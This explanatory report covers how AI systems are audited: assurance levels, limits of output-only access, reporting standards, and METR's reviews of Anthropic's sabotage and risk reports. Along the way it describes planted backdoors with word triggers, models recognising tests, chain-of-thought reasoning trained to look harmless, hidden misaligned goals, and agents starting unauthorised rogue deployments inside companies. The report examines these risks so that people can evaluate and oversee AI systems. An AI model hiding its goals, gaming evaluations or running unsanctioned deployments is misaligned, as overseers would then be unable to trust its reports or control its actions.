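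The researchers kept only questions that had caused at least one error in a panel of earlier models, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The study also has no human baseline for consistency, so it cannot show that people are more consistent than the models. Each person answered a question only once. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), but that result does not show how often one person would be right on all four attempts.

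Which measure to use depends on how the output will be used and whether anyone checks it. Average accuracy may be enough for a tool that drafts letters for a clerk to read. The pass mark should require consistency if a program acts on each answer without anyone checking it, or if patients with the same problem should get the same advice however they phrase it.

### The four assurance levels

Besides the number and choice of trials, uncertainty depends on how long the auditors worked, what they could see and how far they had to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues grade these factors on a scale of four assurance levels. The dates in the last row are estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

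| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff interviews | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
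| Methods | Private tests and limited red teaming | Repeats of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, checks that customers get the audited model | Constant automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
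| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
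| Readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels describe confidence in a conclusion, not the safety of the company, so a Level 3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer is reckless. At Level 1, the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call such a short exercise an audit. A typical Level 1 conclusion is that the auditors tested the system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The conclusion should state the time and access, because without them a reader could conclude that the system cannot help with such attacks.

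The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the largest in practice. At Level 2 the auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At Level 3 they mostly stop relying on that assumption, and at Level 4 they assume a well-funded opponent is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for Level 4 from how arms control treaties are verified, and they think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might one day need it.

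Assessments don't always fit one column. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its duration and evidence resemble Level 2, but it examined a single question and did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. A single grade would hide these limits, so auditors should report duration, access and methods along with the level.

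### How access limits the conclusion

Output-only access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as the minimum for an audit, is enough to prove that a model has a fault. It gives much weaker evidence that a model has no faults, which is one reason Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that activates when a message contains five particular words in a particular order. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible sequences, so an auditor who ran 300,000 trials would almost certainly miss the right one. The 3/*n* limit from those clean trials would still be correct for ordinary messages, but it would be irrelevant to anyone who knows the five words, because the attack works every time for them. An auditor with the weights could look for the mechanism itself, and one with the training data could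 look for the examples that taught it, although current tools for reading a model's internals have had mixed results.

Developers' fear of leaks is a good reason not to give auditors their own copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop them from running analyses or reading decision records on the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to read, though they would have to trust the summary.

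If the company still refuses, the auditor should limit the conclusion to what they were able to test. An auditor who could only send messages to the model would mislead readers by writing "We found no backdoor." It would be more accurate to write "We could not test for backdoors because we did not have access to the weights or the training data." This is less reassuring, but a regulator can respond by asking the company for that access.

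### What a report must disclose

Readers can check a verdict only if they know how the auditor reached it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its checklist gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partially meets, and none for the rest. The standard draws on an earlier checklist and on omissions found in recent reports, and it was revised after comments from specialists in testing and in weapons research.

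*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025. The researchers looked for places where more detail would have helped readers, and for recommendations that developers would find hard to follow. The difficulty of following them matters because a standard that nobody can meet will have little influence on what companies publish.

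A report can score high on such a checklist by describing weak tests well. The total can also hide a serious gap. A report could meet nine of ten criteria but omit the number of trials, which readers need to calculate an upper limit. Audit Cards, another format proposed in 2025, adds information about the audit's context, including who the auditors were and what access they had.

Redactions need an explanation. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to go further and say whether the redactions were justified and whether any of them concerns a point on which they disagree with the company. This lets a reviewer warn the public about a misleading redaction without revealing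 the redacted material.

For the hospital's chatbot, a checkable report could be short: "On 14 January we asked the chatbot in daily use 500 questions written by nurses, each of them once. The annex lists the model version, prompt, leaflets and filter, and gives 50 of the questions. Two doctors graded every answer separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Three answers were unsafe. On 2 December, before any testing, the hospital set a pass mark of 1% for the measured rate of unsafe answers. The true rate for questions like these could be as high as 1.5%. We did not try to provoke unsafe answers, and we had no access to the model's weights or training data."

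The hospital could still announce that its chatbot had passed. But a patients' group that wanted strong evidence of a true rate below 1% could see from the report that 500 questions were too few and ask for 4,000.

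## Judging a developer's own safety argument

Nobody can test for a catastrophe by putting 500 questions to a model and counting the unsafe answers, as the hospital's auditor could with the chatbot. The developer of a frontier model also holds most of the evidence about whether a catastrophe is likely. The developer may therefore write an argument, sometimes called a safety case, that the risk is low, and an outside reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the argument.

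Judging a safety argument differs from working through a checklist because every fact in the argument can be true and still not support the conclusion. Suppose the hospital argues that its chatbot cannot seriously hurt anyone because the filter blocks all drug doses. An auditor with a checklist confirms that the hospital installed the filter and that it blocked every dose in a test. A reviewer of the argument asks whether the chatbot could hurt someone without mentioning a dose, for example by telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday.

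### The parts of the argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a safety argument about Anthropic's own models, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. The report defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

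| Part | In the pilot report | What a reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of such sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low, but not negligible | What would prove this wrong? |
| Threat model | Nine routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning a future model's training data | Is a route missing? |
| Evidence | Capability tests, alignment audits, observed use | Would it look different if the claim were false? |
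| Assumptions | Nothing in training made the model's written reasoning misleading | Who checked, and how? |
| Scope | Also covers future models that are similar enough | Which change would end the similarity? |

Later arguments have more layers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four narrower claims support it, and the report doesn't rate the danger lower than "unlikely" in any one of them.

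Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to a strong argument, but only if they fail independently. Suppose two checks each miss a hidden fault one time in five. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25, but if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, both will still miss it one time in five. A reviewer therefore has to look for weaknesses that several pieces of evidence share. One that Anthropic lists among its own argument's limitations is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

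### The pilot review of October 2025

METR reviewed the pilot report between August and October 2025. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material METR received, which included the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed its threshold for autonomy.

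METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that no training had quietly reduced a relevant ability. It then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had reported a concern about the risk report.

Anthropic first answered one of these questions by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. The answer mattered because some of the evidence came from reading the chain of thought, and such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

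METR graded each main claim on whether Anthropic had given adequate information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It called a fault "critical" only if the fault was likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the original issues.

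Several of the faults concerned evidence that was true but proved little. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated. Anthropic had also cited experiments in which auditors found objectives that researchers had planted in a model. METR replied that those behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something subtle.

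METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. It mostly agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, though it thought Anthropic had overestimated how much its tests could reveal about either.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether the removed text was relevant to any disagreement. METR found the redactions justified. But its view of Opus 4's abilities depended partly on a redacted estimate of the increase in effective training compute over the model's predecessor, which METR could not verify.

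### Opus 4.6 in March 2026

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again claimed that the risk from a misaligned model was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and the full report, including five passages missing from the public version.

Some answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, and it disclosed that the scan had failed for 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of the unscanned environments and found them no more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed faults in an experiment on secret side tasks that had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about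 the model's ability but slightly more worried about unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed with the overall claim but was "uncertain" about one of its four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR also found very little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

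METR also wanted Anthropic to restore the pilot report's stated assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The argument that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at another company depended on this assumption, and readers who don't know about it cannot notice if it stops being true.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

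METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) drew on the survey questions, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim.

The answer options were too coarse. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

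The survey's framing may have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five employees gave more worrying answers at first. Three said a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again, but not the others, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

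METR considered the small sample a minor fault and the coarse yes-or-no answers a significant one, and a short calculation supports that ranking. If the 16 employees were a random sample and all said no, the 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes would be about 17%. If 160 randomly sampled employees all said no, the limit would be about 2%. But the larger survey would still show only how many people put the chance above 50%, and METR's own trials with software developers had led METR to doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

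There was also a gap in Anthropic's reasoning from "the model cannot fully automate research" to "the risk is low". METR objected that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have ruled this out.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests and months of public use had produced no credible sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence about the model, but most of it did not exist in February, so it cannot show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for its claim at the time.

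Anthropic planned to correct its report, so on 27 April METR sent the company two versions of its review, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for the expected corrections. The updated version drops a minor issue and a significant one, which was that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) recommends the original, which assesses the argument Anthropic submitted. The main text of the updated version doesn't mention the miscount. Both versions include the coarse answers and the gap in the reasoning as issues, because Anthropic could not fix them by rewording its summary.

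### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

In each of these reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had framed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR itself chose the question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard such a deployment would be to stop.

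Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. This makes it easier to see what a reassuring conclusion depends on. If a company says its agents are harmless because they lack the ability, that argument will no longer hold when the company trains a more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

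METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies could not veto the public report, but they approved which private information METR could publish and could have details removed or anonymized. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did.

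METR acknowledges that needing good relations with the companies affected its report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These choices may not have changed the main conclusion, which is about the industry as a whole, but they prevent customers from using the report to find out which company's safeguards are weakest.

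### The August report and the November assessment

METR examined two parts of Anthropic's August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

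For the section on automated research, METR could use private data from its 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data included training metrics, computing power by type of work and forecasts for a future model. METR could therefore make its own estimate of the speed of research and compare it with Anthropic's public statements.

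METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. As Lorica reports, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

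METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration by putting it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording was not false, and it counts in Anthropic's favour that it believed its estimate was probably too high. But a factor of 2 was also the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to that threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered this omission.

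METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk and that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a company should reach before the danger becomes high.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 from public material alone

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Using only what Anthropic had published, they agreed that the conclusion was probably right but criticised the evidence for it.

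Much of the finding depended on a few people's judgement. Possibly fewer than ten experts had taken part in the main tests, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had given the model too few resources. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at a specialist's rate of $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at the price of a related model. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with a larger allowance.

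Readers could use public material to count the experts, compare the resources and check whether the conclusion followed, but not to check whether Anthropic had summarised the experts' opinions accurately. For example, Anthropic had published that five employees first gave more worrying answers in the survey about Opus 4.6, so any careful reader could have questioned the result. But only private correspondence with METR revealed that one of them never directly answered.

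The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had apparently not asked anyone outside the company to check this finding, although it had sought outside checks for other risks of the same model. In October, Anthropic named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as one of the evaluators it was working with.

### The criteria reviewers used

None of these reviewers had a pass mark, but they applied similar criteria.

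| Criterion | A fault it exposed | What remained a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is relevant | Anthropic treated weakness against jailbreaks as a sign of weak planning | How much weight the other evidence deserves |
| The test would reveal the danger | The survey's lowest answer covered everything below 50% | How sensitive a test must be |
| The conclusion follows | Anthropic ruled out full automation, but not a large acceleration | Which other routes to harm are plausible |
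| The argument states its assumptions | Anthropic left out the condition about other developers using Claude | Which assumptions the conclusion needs |
| The summary is faithful | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | When an omission misleads |

METR's severity grades also depend on what the reviewer already believes. METR calls a fault critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. In the May review, METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some faults critical. The same survey could therefore get a milder grade if reviewers already consider the model safe. It would be clearer to give one grade to the argument alone and another to the conclusion after considering all the evidence.

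"Very low" is vague too. Two reviewers could agree on those words while one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other one in a million. METR made a related criticism of the Opus 4.6 report, that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a limit, a company can dismiss each new incident as too minor to matter.

### Who frames the question, and who could cheat

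A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may never examine a danger the developer left out. The pilot report, for instance, did not cover help with biological weapons, so METR's agreement with it has no bearing on that risk. METR distinguishes this kind of review from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case. The Frontier Risk Report is closer to such an assessment, but it required the cooperation of four companies and covered only one kind of danger. A reviewer with less time could at least list the risks the developer excluded.

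Even if Anthropic never used its right to veto several of the reviews, that right is a weakness, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid a veto. In the spring of 2026, METR's freedom to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports reduced this risk, since people might have noticed if a review never appeared. Its freedom to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions also helped. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

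In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She works at METR but writes in her own name. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate, and readers could judge the evaluators.

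Reviewing a vague claim can still be useful, though she is right that a verdict on one is worth little. METR's review explained exactly why the survey could not support Anthropic's conclusion. Evidence will also be hardest to publish where publishing it matters most. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November assessment to avoid helping competitors move faster.

METR also acknowledged, after the pilot review, that it had relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims and that its process would not withstand a developer trying to game it. It had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. Anthropic discovered the mistaken answer about the chain of thought by searching its own records and reported what it found, which a dishonest company would not have done. METR's agreement is therefore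 better evidence that Anthropic had not made a large mistake than that it had not lied. With the employee-like access it received in October 2026, METR's staff may be able to look up some of the answers themselves, if they know which records to ask for.
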